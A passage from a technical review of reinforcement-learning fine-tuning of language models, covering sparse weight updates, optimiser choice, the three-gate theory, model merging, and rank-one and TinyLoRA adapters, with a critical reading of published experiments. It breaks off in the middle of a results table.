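Developers generally use lower learning rates for RL than for SFT, because large changes to the policy can make RL unstable. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, GRPO became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005. The difference in learning rates therefore probably explains part of the gap between published RL and SFT models.

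There may be a gap between SFT and RL even at equal learning rates, because successive steps add up when they go in the same direction. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model with SFT and with RL, both on programming problems and at a learning rate of 0.000001. At step 50 they compared the current gradient with the running average of earlier gradients. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, was 0.997 for SFT and −0.007 for RL.

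Mukherjee and colleagues use this result to argue that RL gains little from momentum, the part of AdamW that averages recent gradients. The result may also help explain why RL changes fewer stored weights. With SFT, a weight of 0.02 that keeps moving the same way needs about 61 steps to show a change. If each step is equally likely to go up or down, the typical distance after $n$ steps is only $\sqrt{n}$ step lengths, so the same weight needs about $61^2 \approx 3{,}700$ steps. Many RL runs are much shorter. However, the comparison between SFT and RL comes from a single moment in one run of each, and gradients may be unusually consistent early in SFT, while the model is still learning the layout of the answers.

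### The choice of optimiser

Mukherjee and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics with four optimisers to find out which part of AdamW matters in RL. AdamW combines momentum with adaptive steps, which depend on the recent size of each weight's gradients. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has neither, and the other two optimisers have one each.

| Optimiser | Momentum | Adaptive steps | Weights unchanged | Effective rank | Average test score |
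|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Yes | Yes | 91.3% | 88% | 69.5% |
| RMSProp | No | Yes | 86.5% | 85% | 71.1% |
| SGD with momentum | Yes | No | 99.99% | 26% | 67.3% |
| SGD | No | No | 99.99% | 26% | 70.0% |

The effective rank is the share of directions needed to make up 99% of an update's size. The percentages of unchanged weights use the old tolerance, so they are probably too high, but that error is far too small to explain the difference between optimisers. The difference arises because weights with small gradients barely move under SGD, while AdamW and RMSProp adaptively enlarge the steps for these weights, which lifts many of them over the rounding threshold.

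The learning rates differed too, at 0.1 for SGD and 0.000001 for AdamW. AdamW rescales the gradients, which are tiny in RL, so the two rates are not directly comparable. When Mukherjee and colleagues converted AdamW's steps into equivalent SGD learning rates, most fell between 1 and 10. SGD at 0.1 therefore moved most weights less than AdamW did, which by itself would make its updates sparser.

Models trained with SGD and AdamW had similar test scores, although SGD changed 0.01% of the stored weights and AdamW changed 8.7%. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

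### Where the visible changes occur

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding cannot be the whole explanation, because the master copy accumulates small steps and would eventually reveal them. In their view, RL must also keep directing its changes to some weights rather than others. (Steps that cancel each other out would stay hidden too, without any such preference.)

Evidence comes from comparing five RL models that different developers trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using different data and algorithms. The overlap between each pair of models is the number of weights that changed in both, divided by the number that changed in at least one. In one layer reported in detail, the average overlap for each matrix was between 0.55 and 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for random selections.

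The overlap is moderately higher than chance. For example, a ratio of 0.58 against a chance level of 0.43 would result if two runs each changed 60% of the weights and 44% of all weights changed in both, rather than the 36% expected by chance. The shared positions also formed stripes. In three of the four attention matrices, which control how the model combines information from different tokens, some whole rows changed more than others, and in the fourth, some whole columns did. The stripes were visible after 240 steps and persisted as more weights changed, and models from the Llama and Mistral families had similar ones.

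### A theory with three gates

Zhu and colleagues explain these observations with their three-gate theory. The first gate limits the size of each step, the second determines where it goes, and the third is rounding.

To argue for the first gate, Zhu and colleagues treat an RL step as an attempt to fit an ideal target policy, which raises the probability of high-reward answers but otherwise stays close to the current policy. They prove that, for small steps, the KL divergence between the new policy and the current one is at most about as large as the divergence between the target and the current policy.

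They then turn a limit on the policy into a limit on the weights. Let $\Delta$ be the change in all the weights and $K$ the largest divergence allowed in one step. For small changes,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F \Delta$$

The matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, describes how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to changes in the weights. If the response is at least $\mu$ in every direction in which the update can go, it follows that

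$$\|\Delta\|_2 \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

where $\|\Delta\|_2$ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With $K = 0.0002$ and $\mu = 1$, for example, the length can't exceed about 0.02.

Many RL algorithms have no KL penalty. For these, Zhu and colleagues derive a similar limit from the clipping of probability ratios. Their proof assumes that clipping keeps every ratio within the permitted range. In practice, clipping only removes the incentive to move a ratio further once it has left the range, so the limit is less strict than the proof suggests.

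The second gate concerns the structure of the pretrained weight matrices. Any matrix can be split into simple pieces of rank one:

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

Each piece responds to one input direction $v_i$ and produces an output in one direction $u_i$. The piece's strength $\sigma_i$ is called a singular value, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. The directions of the strongest pieces are called the principal directions.

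Write $\Delta W$ for the change in one matrix, $\delta_W$ for its share of the permitted divergence and $\mu_W$ for the corresponding minimum response. The limits for the matrix are

$$\|\Delta W\|_F \le \sqrt{\frac{2\delta_W}{\mu_W}}, \qquad |\Delta\sigma_k| \le \|\Delta W\|_2, \qquad \sin\Theta_k \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}}$$

Here $\|\Delta W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is the largest singular value of the change, which is never larger than $\|\Delta W\|_F$. By the middle formula, no singular value can change by more than $\|\Delta W\|_2$. In the last formula, $\Theta_k$ is the largest angle by which training rotates the space spanned by the $k$ strongest directions. If $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is 0.1 and the gap between the two singular values is 2, the sine is at most 0.05, so the angle is less than 3 degrees. If the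 gap is 0.05, the limit on the sine is 2, which doesn't restrict the rotation because a sine never exceeds 1.

The third gate is the rounding of small changes, which hides them from anyone who compares stored weights.

The proofs show that small policy steps mean small weight changes, under the stated assumptions, and that small weight changes preserve the strongest directions when the gaps are large enough. Neither result is specific to RL, since the same limits would apply to an SFT step with the same small divergence. The results also cover only one step at a time, and a thousand small steps in one direction can add up to a large change.

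A limit on divergence allows longer steps in directions to which the model's outputs respond weakly. If the response is 100 times weaker, the step can be ten times longer. But the gradient determines which of the allowed steps training takes, so the proofs do not show that RL avoids the principal directions. Zhu and colleagues could not measure the responses directly in such large models, so this part of the theory depends on experiments that use the principal weights as a substitute.

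### Singular values and principal weights

Across several pairs of models, RL left the singular values almost the same and rotated the strongest directions only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. The fairest comparison uses Qwen3 14B, because the SFT and RL versions started from the same model and scored similarly in mathematics. But nobody matched the total size of the two updates. A larger update usually causes more rotation whatever its direction, so the comparison does not show that the direction of RL's update explains the smaller rotation.

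To study individual weights, Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from only its strongest components. The principal weights are those at the positions with the largest entries in the rebuilt matrix. RL changed fewer of these weights than chance would predict, and more of the weights with small values.

Rounding alone might produce both results. Principal weights tend to be large, and a large weight has to move further before its bf16 value changes. Neighbouring bf16 values are 64 times as far apart near 0.1 as near 0.001. Zhu and colleagues found that the principal weights that did change often had small stored values. When they left those out, the overlap fell further, as expected if rounding were the cause. A better test would be to compare principal weights with other weights of the same size, or to check for the pattern in the 32-bit master copies.

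They also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with RL while freezing different sets of weights. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

| Weights that could change | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal weights | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| All other weights | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Small weights | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
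| Small or non-principal weights | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random selection | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

The principal weights gave the worst results at both points, as the theory predicts. But they trailed an equal number of other weights by only about 1.5 points, and Zhu and colleagues do not report repeated runs. Rounding could also contribute to this gap, because it hides more of the steps when only large weights can move.

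The same patterns appeared in RL models trained to search the web, use software tools or carry out long tasks, and in two models trained with the preference methods DPO and SimPO. The first gate is harder to apply to the preference methods, because its proof concerns on-policy RL and these methods can learn from fixed sets of answers. An explanation based on small updates and rounding fits them better.

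### Scrambled layers

Zhu and colleagues tested the second gate more directly by scrambling two layers of Qwen3 4B before training. In both layers, they multiplied one attention matrix by a rotation and the next matrix by a matching rotation, so that the rotations cancelled out. In one of the layers, they also reordered the attention heads, which are parts of the layer that work in parallel. This scrambling changed the individual weights without changing the model's answers.

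They then ran the same RL training on the scrambled and the original model. The positions of the changed weights overlapped between the two models no more than expected by chance in the scrambled layers, but the overlap remained high in the other layers.

The experiment shows that the positions of the changes depend on the numbers in the matrices, since the model's behaviour was the same. Zhu and colleagues also take it as strong causal evidence that the model's geometry steers the updates. But a rotation preserves every singular value and turns the principal directions along with the matrix, so the structure that the second gate refers to was still there. The rotation did change the size of each weight, which affects rounding and, through AdamW, the update steps. Reordering the heads also moves their weights to new positions, so training could change the same weights as before and still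 appear to change different ones.

### Adapters that start from the principal directions

If RL works best away from the principal directions, an adapter built from them should do badly. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, initialises the adapter with the principal components of the pretrained matrix and freezes the remainder. Zhu and colleagues note that Thinking Machines expected such variants to bring further gains in RL.

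PiSSA had no clear advantage over LoRA in 200-step training runs on the DeepSeek model, which covered three adapter sizes and three learning rates, or in a partial repeat of the test on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. At higher learning rates, PiSSA's training often collapsed earlier than LoRA's.

This agrees with the theory's prediction, but the collapses could have another cause. In ordinary LoRA, the adapter's matrix $B$ starts at zero, while in PiSSA both $A$ and $B$ start with the large values of the strongest pieces. A step of the same size in either matrix can therefore change their product, $BA$, more in PiSSA. PiSSA may just need a lower learning rate, and at the lower rates in the experiment it was not clearly worse than LoRA.

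### Shared positions, different directions

Wu and colleagues looked at separate RL runs because developers sometimes merge two models by averaging their weights, to combine their abilities without more training. Merging RL models usually made them worse, even though sparse updates leave most weights unchanged. Two mathematics models based on Qwen2.5-Math 7B scored 72.5% and 80.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The merged model scored 63.0%, below the 71.5% of the model from which both had started.

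To find out why, Wu and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the two models' updates in each layer. It was close to zero in nearly every layer, both for this pair and for a pair of smaller models. They conclude that separate RL runs take unrelated shortcuts through weight space. Their conclusion seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that separate runs change many of the same weights.

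But the two findings are compatible. Suppose one run changes four weights by (1, 1, 1, 1) and another changes the same four by (1, −1, 1, −1). The positions agree completely, yet the cosine similarity is zero, because the second and fourth changes cancel out the first and third in the comparison. Wu and colleagues' own counts show something similar in the 7-billion-parameter pair:

| Pair of models | Changed by the first | Changed by the second | Changed by both | Expected by chance | Shared changes in opposite directions |
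|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two mathematics models, 7B | 14.3% | 23.3% | 11.5% | 3.3% | 49% |
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) and DeepCoder (code), 1.5B | 22.6% | 29.7% | 18.5% | 6.7% | 10% |

The two larger models had over three times as many changed weights in common as two random selections would. But they moved those shared weights in the same direction only about half the time. This would happen if the starting model largely determined which weights could visibly change, through their size and the rounding, while the data and the randomness of each run determined the direction of the change.

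In the smaller pair, by contrast, 90% of the shared changes went in the same direction, so the changes from these two separate RL runs were related. Wu and colleagues do not report a cosine similarity for the two models, but it is unlikely to be near zero. Both models came from the same developers, so similar training may explain the agreement.

Merging still failed for this pair. The average of the two models solved 15.2% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, while the mathematics model solved 32.9% and the programming model 36.6%. Updates in opposite or unrelated directions therefore do not fully explain why merging fails. Some scores look unreliable. DeepCoder is listed at 4.8% on the school-level problems of GSM8K but at 57.3% on the much harder MATH, which suggests that the scoring program often failed to recognise its answers.

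## Reinforcement learning with rank-one adapters

A rank-one adapter cannot reproduce the nearly full-rank updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured after RL, but it can reach the same score with a different weight update. In *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines reported that rank-one adapters did as well as full fine-tuning in RL on mathematics. In SFT, low-rank adapters did worse than full fine-tuning once the training set was large enough.

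### Rank one against full fine-tuning

The experiments used models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and adapters with ranks from 1 to 512. Adapters and full fine-tuning work best at different learning rates, so a comparison at one shared rate can favour either. Thinking Machines therefore trained every configuration at a range of learning rates and compared the best results.

Thinking Machines used RL to train the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and MATH. They avoided Qwen models here because Alibaba had included data in pretraining that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what a model learned from RL. On both datasets, even rank-one adapters matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning to within the noise of RL, and they worked well over a wider range of learning rates. Thinking Machines give no margin of error for the comparison of peak accuracy.

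A larger run used DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 problems, mostly harder than those in MATH. With the best learning rate for each rank, training progressed almost identically for adapters of different sizes and for full fine-tuning. They also performed almost identically on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which were not in the training data. With both methods, answers grew longer as the models began to backtrack and check their own work. However, this run trained Qwen3 8B, so the concern about Qwen's pretraining data applies to it.

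### Running out of capacity in SFT

For SFT, Thinking Machines trained on a dataset of instructions (Tulu 3) and one of worked reasoning (OpenThoughts3), and measured the loss during a single pass over the data. With full fine-tuning and high-rank adapters, the loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower-rank adapters followed the same line at first, then learned more slowly, and the slowdown came sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines interprets this slowdown as the adapters running out of capacity.

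Baseten (2025), a company that runs AI models for customers, saw a similar pattern when it trained a model to write clinical notes. At 30,000 examples, ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning, while rank 8 and above still matched it. With fewer examples, all the ranks matched full fine-tuning. The contrast with RL therefore appears only as the SFT dataset grows.

### How much one reward can reveal

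Thinking Machines had expected RL to need little capacity, because of how the reward enters the policy gradient. For one episode, the gradient estimate is a product:

$$G = \hat{A}\, S, \qquad S = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $S$ holds one number for every trainable weight, while the advantage $\hat{A}$ is a single number. $S$ depends on the answer and the current weights but not on the score, because the model writes the answer before anything grades it. Any information $G$ contains about the reward function $R$ must therefore come through $\hat{A}$.

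Information theory turns this into a limit. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the average number of bits that $X$ reveals about $Y$, and the entropy $H(X)$ is the average number of bits needed to record $X$. According to the data-processing inequality, nothing calculated from $X$ can reveal more about $Y$ than $X$ does. If $h$ stands for everything that has happened in training so far, then

$$I(G; R \mid h) \;\le\; I(S, \hat{A}; R \mid h) \;=\; I(\hat{A}; R \mid S, h) \;\le\; H(\hat{A} \mid h)$$

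The first step holds because $G$ is calculated from $S$ and $\hat{A}$. The equality holds because $S$ alone provides no new information about $R$. The last step holds because $\hat{A}$ cannot provide more bits of information than it contains.

If an answer is graded only as right or wrong, its reward contains at most one bit of information. Comparing answers within a group adds no information, because the advantages of 32 answers are computed from their 32 rewards. The reward averages a full bit per answer only when the model is right half the time. It averages 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%.

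In the MATH experiment, Thinking Machines used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most 320,000 bits at one bit per answer. A rank-one adapter on every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, almost ten times as many. Allen-Zhu and Li had found that a network can store about two bits per parameter, so the adapter might hold around 6 million bits.

SFT data contain far more information. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it, and the total loss in the first pass over a dataset gives the length of the compressed version. That length is an upper estimate of what the model needs to store to memorise the data, and for typical training text it is about one bit per token. Memorising 10,000 written solutions of 1,000 tokens each could therefore take 10 million bits, more than the rank-one adapter could hold. That is 31 times the limit for the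 RL run, which had 32 times as many answers. However, a model can learn to solve similar problems without memorising every solution, so this overestimates what SFT needs.

Thinking Machines also applied the count to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose training used about 5.3 million answers and so supplied at most 5.3 million bits. They therefore predict that a low-rank adapter could replicate the result, but they did not run that experiment.

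### What the count leaves open

The limit is the most a model can learn from an episode, and it may learn less. If every answer in a group is wrong, the model learns nothing from that group, whatever the size of its adapter. Kazakov and Javat (2026) may have encountered this in *Structure Over Scale* when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on very hard mathematics problems. None of their adapters raised its score above 4%, probably because it found too few right answers to learn from. Qwen3 8B reached 79% with the same training.

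The argument also applies only to policy gradients with a single reward at the end of the answer. Thinking Machines note that an RL method that also learned to predict its environment could extract more information from an episode. A method with denser feedback could do so too. One example is *SRPO* (2026), in which a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's score on AIME problems.

A more basic gap in the argument is that the number of bits in the reward does not determine how large a weight change the model needs. Suppose the reward conveys only whether a model should answer in verse or in prose. That is one bit, but acting on it takes whatever weight change makes this particular model write verse, and the argument does not show that a rank-one change is enough. Even if a suitable rank-one change exists, training may fail to find it.

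The MATH experiments are also a weak test of the bit count. The rank-one adapter had ten times as many parameters as bits, so it was far from the predicted limit. Its success is consistent with the theory but doesn't show how small an adapter can get before it limits RL. Finding that point would require testing adapters with far fewer parameters than a rank-one adapter has.

### Conditions for matching full fine-tuning

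The result depends on where the adapters go. The paper that introduced LoRA recommended adding them only to the attention matrices, but Thinking Machines got much better results with adapters on the MLP layers, which process each token separately and contain most of a model's weights. In SFT on Llama 3.1 8B, an attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than an MLP-only adapter with 240 million, and adding attention adapters to the MLP ones didn't improve results further. Attention-only adapters also did worse in RL on MATH. This may be because the layers with the most weights contribute most to the effect of a small gradient step, so leaving them out would make training behave quite differently from full fine-tuning.

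Adapters also need a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning does. A sweep over 14 Llama and Qwen models in SFT gave a ratio of 9.8, and the RL experiments gave a similar one. Thinking Machines have no good explanation for this number. Their attempt at a theory predicts a ratio that grows with the model's width, reaching 64 at a width of 4,096. For runs of fewer than about 100 steps, they suggest a ratio of 15, because an adapter learns slowly at first. Its matrix $B$ starts at zero, and until $B$ has grown, changes to $A$ have almost no effect.

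The best learning rate hardly depends on the rank, provided the adapter has the usual scaling:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, BA$$

The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ rank-one pieces, and each piece has the same expected change in the first step. Dividing by $r$ turns the sum into an average, so the expected change in the weights is the same at every rank. In the SFT experiments, the best learning rate varied by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512, but it was lower for rank one.

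In supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 reasoning examples, adapters fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, and a higher rank did not help. Thinking Machines believes this is because training a product of two matrices works differently from training one matrix directly.

Under these conditions, LoRA also saves computation. For an $N \times N$ matrix, full fine-tuning needs about $3N^2$ multiplications per token: $N^2$ to calculate the output, $N^2$ to pass the gradient back to earlier layers and $N^2$ to calculate the gradient of the weights. LoRA replaces the last of these with a much smaller calculation, so it needs slightly more than two thirds as many multiplications. In RL, the model also has to generate answers, and LoRA does not reduce the computation for that step.

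### Replications

In a guide to the Thinking Machines experiments, Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, repeated the rank-one test with its own 3-billion-parameter model, SmolLM3. It trained the model on mathematics problems for 500 steps, with a learning rate ten times as high for the adapter as for full fine-tuning. The adapter's reward curve matched that of full fine-tuning, and the adapter needed much less memory. The guide shows only rewards during training, so the comparison gives little evidence of performance on new problems. A public code repository, mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, also reports that adapters matched full fine-tuning in both SFT and RL on small amounts of data, again with about ten times the learning rate.

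Before the Thinking Machines article, *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) used RL to train somewhat larger adapters on a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already learned to reason from a larger model's answers. It compared the results with five public models that other developers had fully fine-tuned from the same starting model on the same data. The adapters did better in four of the five comparisons. Their averages over six tests ranged from 48.2% to 50.6%, compared with 41.6% to 48.7% for the public models. Training and testing the best adapter cost about $9.

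The comparison favours the adapters, because Wang and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, chosen by its score on the same tests. Two of these tests have only 30 problems each, so one more correct answer raises the score on either by 3.3 points. Their comparison of ranks is more informative about capacity, although it did not include rank one. After training on 1,390 problems, adapters of rank 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 all scored between 47.0% and 48.9%, up from 41.2% before training, and rank 16 scored highest.

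Wang and colleagues suggest that the adapters mainly learn the format of a reasoned answer without changing the model's knowledge. They found that accuracy peaked around the time the reward for correct formatting stopped improving or became unstable. This fits their hypothesis, but they did not check whether full fine-tuning behaves differently.

### A failure at rank one

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) report the clearest negative result in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on about 17,400 mathematics problems, and the rank-one adapter's reported average score was no better than the untrained model's. They conclude that RLVR needs a minimum trainable capacity and advise against very low ranks.

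The reported averages do not match the six test scores listed for each model, so the last column gives the plain mean of those scores.

| Training | Reported average | Mean of the six listed scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 36.6% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 42.3% | 36.3% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9% | 37.8% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5% | 36.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9% | 38.8% |

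Rank one comes last among the trained models either way. But by the plain mean, full fine-tuning gained only 2.2 points and rank 32 gained nothing. Training achieved little at any rank, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much capacity RL needs.

A shortage of capacity, in Thinking Machines' sense, is probably not the cause. A rank-32 adapter had 1.55% as many parameters as the model, so a rank-one adapter should have about 0.05%, or roughly 700,000. (Yin and colleagues list 0.0015%, which is inconsistent with the rank-32 figure.) With eight answers per problem, one pass over the data supplies at most 139,000 bits of information, far fewer than the adapter's estimated number of parameters.

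The learning rate is a more likely explanation. Yin and colleagues used 0.00001 for every method, including full fine-tuning, and the other rates they tried for LoRA were lower. If that rate suited full fine-tuning, the best rate for an adapter would be near 0.0001 under the tenfold rule. A rank-one change may also be unable to express what this model needed to learn. Testing a range of learning rates at rank one would help to separate the two explanations.

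Other adapters in the experiment had the same nominal rank of 32 but very different results. DoRA, which trains the size and direction of the weights separately, averaged 46.6%, more than full fine-tuning. PiSSA, which starts from the principal directions, collapsed to 0.2%, and MiLoRA, which starts from the weakest, fell to 18.0%. The adapters had similar room to store information, so differences this large must come from how training proceeds.

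### Slower learning on harder tasks

Whether rank one is enough may also depend on the task. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, kalomaze compared ranks 1, 4, 16 and 64 on three tasks. Rank one was enough to teach a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to keep a growing list of names in alphabetical order, though full fine-tuning did slightly better. When the same model had to put shuffled sentences into a sensible order, ranks 1 and 4 did clearly worse than the higher ranks after 100 steps. The gaps were wider for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics problems that needed long answers.

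The rewards at low rank were still rising when the run on shuffled sentences ended, and kalomaze suspects that small adapters may only need more time. The scaling of the adapters may also have favoured the higher ranks, because these runs divided the adapter's output by $\sqrt{r}$ instead of $r$. Thinking Machines calculates that, with this scaling and an optimiser such as AdamW, the expected first change in the weights grows with $\sqrt{r}$. At the same learning rate, that change is eight times as large for a rank-64 adapter as for a rank-one adapter. Larger steps could therefore explain part of the apparent benefit of higher rank.

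### Too high a rank

Kazakov and Javat found the opposite problem when they trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on the 5,399 hardest problems in DeepMath, using the same learning rate at every rank.

| Rank | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79.3% |
| 4 | 79.3% |
| 8 | 78.1% |
| 16 | 76.2% |
| 32 | 77.3% |
| 64 | 73.1% |
| 128 | 4.7% |
| 256 | 2.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 77.3% |

These figures probably measure accuracy on the training problems rather than on a separate test, because the scores from other runs in the same series exactly match their final training accuracies. The model made only one pass through the problems, so it had little opportunity to memorise answers. Full fine-tuning scored 77.3%, 77.7% and 64.5% with three random seeds, so the differences between ranks 1 and 32 mean little, but the collapse at ranks 128 and 256 is far too large to be noise.

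An adapter of rank 256 can represent anything that one of rank 1 can, so the problem must lie in the training, not in the extra capacity itself. Thinking Machines saw no such collapse at rank 128 with the same model, but they chose the best learning rate for each setting. With larger batches, the high ranks still failed, and so did rank 64. Because Kazakov and Javat always made one pass over the data, larger batches also meant fewer steps. Even rank 8 dropped from 78.1% to 20.3% when the number of steps fell from 674 to 168.

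Low-rank adapters did less well outside mathematics. On a collection of logic puzzles and similar tasks, a rank-8 adapter solved 11.8% of the test problems and full fine-tuning solved 19.1%. The training set had 10,000 puzzles with eight answers each, so the rewards supplied at most 80,000 bits, and the adapter had 22 million parameters. The information argument therefore gives no reason to expect full fine-tuning to do better. The gap may reflect the settings more than the rank, because each method was run only once, without a search for the best learning rate.

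*Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why a low rank is safer. The KL divergence from the starting policy grew with the adapter's rank in short GRPO runs on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Low-rank adapters also kept their accuracy when trained without a KL penalty. If this holds more widely, RL with a small adapter stays close to the original model partly because of the adapter, not just because of RL.

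They also prove an upper bound on the divergence for a simplified one-layer network. The bound increases with the rank $r$ through the term $(2\sqrt{r} + \sqrt{d} + \sqrt{k})^2$, where $d$ and $k$ are the dimensions of the weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, going from rank 1 to rank 64 raises this term by only about 23%. The proof also assumes that both adapter matrices start with random values, while standard LoRA starts $B$ at zero. The measurements therefore support the claim that low rank limits how far the policy moves better than the theorem does.

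## Learning mathematics with 13 parameters

A rank-one adapter on every matrix of an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million trainable parameters. To find out how much smaller an adapter can be, Morris and colleagues at Meta developed TinyLoRA, which can have as few as one. In February 2026 they reported that RL with 13 trainable parameters raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%.

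### From LoRA to one shared number

LoRA cannot get this small because, even at rank one, its size depends on the width of the model. *LoRA-XS* (2024) removes this dependence. It splits the pretrained matrix $W$ into rank-one pieces, freezes the directions of the $r$ strongest pieces and trains only a small $r \times r$ matrix $R$ between them:

$$W' = W + U \Sigma R V^{\top}$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ hold the output directions $u_i$, strengths $\sigma_i$ and input directions $v_j$ of these pieces. For $r = 2$, the change to the matrix is

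$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2} \sigma_i R_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}$$

For example, if $R_{12}$ is 0.05, an input along the second direction $v_2$ now also produces output along $u_1$ with a strength of $0.05\,\sigma_1$. The matrix $R$ has four entries at $r = 2$ and one at $r = 1$, however large $W$ is.

TinyLoRA goes further and builds $R$ from $u$ fixed random matrices $P_i$, so that training only sets their coefficients $c_i$:

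$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{u} c_i P_i$$

With one coefficient, $R$ might be

$$R = c \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1.2 \\ 0.8 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Training can strengthen, weaken or reverse this pattern, but it can't change the proportions.

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven matrices each, so one coefficient per matrix makes 28 × 7 = 196 trainable numbers. If matrices share coefficients in groups of 16, there are 12 full groups and one group of four, which leaves 13 trainable numbers, or 26 bytes in bf16. Each matrix still changes differently because it has its own principal directions. Like a rank-one adapter, TinyLoRA normally changes every entry of these matrices.

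In tests on 3-billion-parameter models, using two frozen directions worked slightly better than using one, but using more made the results worse, so Morris and colleagues used two in their main experiments. Zhu and colleagues theorise that RL tends to avoid a matrix's principal, or strongest, directions. TinyLoRA can act only through these directions and still improves the model. Even if RL avoids them during full fine-tuning, it can evidently improve a model through them when restricted to them.

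### RL and SFT on school-level problems

In the main experiment, Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. For RL, they used GRPO with four answers per problem and three passes over the data. For each adapter size, they tried seven learning rates, averaged each rate's results over three random seeds and kept the best rate.

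| Trainable numbers | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

RL gained about four points with a single trainable parameter. With 13 parameters, SFT gained seven points, almost half as much as RL did. But making the adapter nine times larger added only one more point for SFT, which worked best with at least a million trainable parameters. Morris and colleagues estimate that SFT needs an update 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same score as RL.

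### Harder problems and a borrowed baseline

A second experiment trained models on 8,523 harder problems, with eight answers per problem, and tested them on GSM8K and five harder sets of mathematics problems. The last column shows each adapter's gain as a share of full training's 14.9-point gain.

| Trainable numbers | Average score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | – |
| 13 | 50.1% | 66% |
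| 49 | 49.6% | 62% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 87% |
| 392 | 54.4% | 95% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 96% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 100% |

The untrained model in this experiment scores 88.2% on GSM8K, although what is supposed to be the same model scored 76% in the first experiment. The scores differ because Morris and colleagues copied the first and last rows from *SimpleRL-Zoo* by Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), which reports those figures for the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, not the Instruct version.

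The two rows also use different decoding methods. Zeng and colleagues tested the untrained model with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and the trained model with sampling, which picks each token at random according to its probability. This choice makes a large difference to a pretrained model's score. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) measured 88.0% on GSM8K for the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B with greedy decoding and 64.9% with sampling. The 88.2% is therefore normal for that model under greedy decoding. Morris and colleagues do not specify the decoding behind their 76%, so it is unclear how much of the 12-point difference comes from the model and how much from the decoding.

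The shares in the table are unreliable for the same reason. If the TinyLoRA runs started from the pretrained model and the tests used sampling, the right baseline is closer to 28%, the average of Kulkarni and colleagues' sampled scores on the same six tests. The shares would then rise to about 81% for 13 numbers and 93% for 196. If the runs started from the Instruct version, as the table's label indicates, training 13 numbers may have achieved much less. Kulkarni and colleagues found that even a large LoRA raised the Instruct version's score on MATH-500 by only 2.9 points, so its score before this training could be close to the 74.6% that Morris and colleagues list for 13 numbers.

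### An independent rerun

Kulkarni and colleagues repeated the method on ten models, with all the matrices in a model sharing the same coefficients. They also tested each model with both kinds of decoding. These are the gains, in percentage points, of the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B after GRPO on the MATH training set:

| Trainable numbers | GSM8K, sampled | GSM8K, greedy | MATH-500, sampled | MATH-500, greedy |
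|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (score) | 64.9% | 88.0% | 43.5% | 64.0% |
| 1 | +3.9 | 0.0 | +4.0 | +0.4 |
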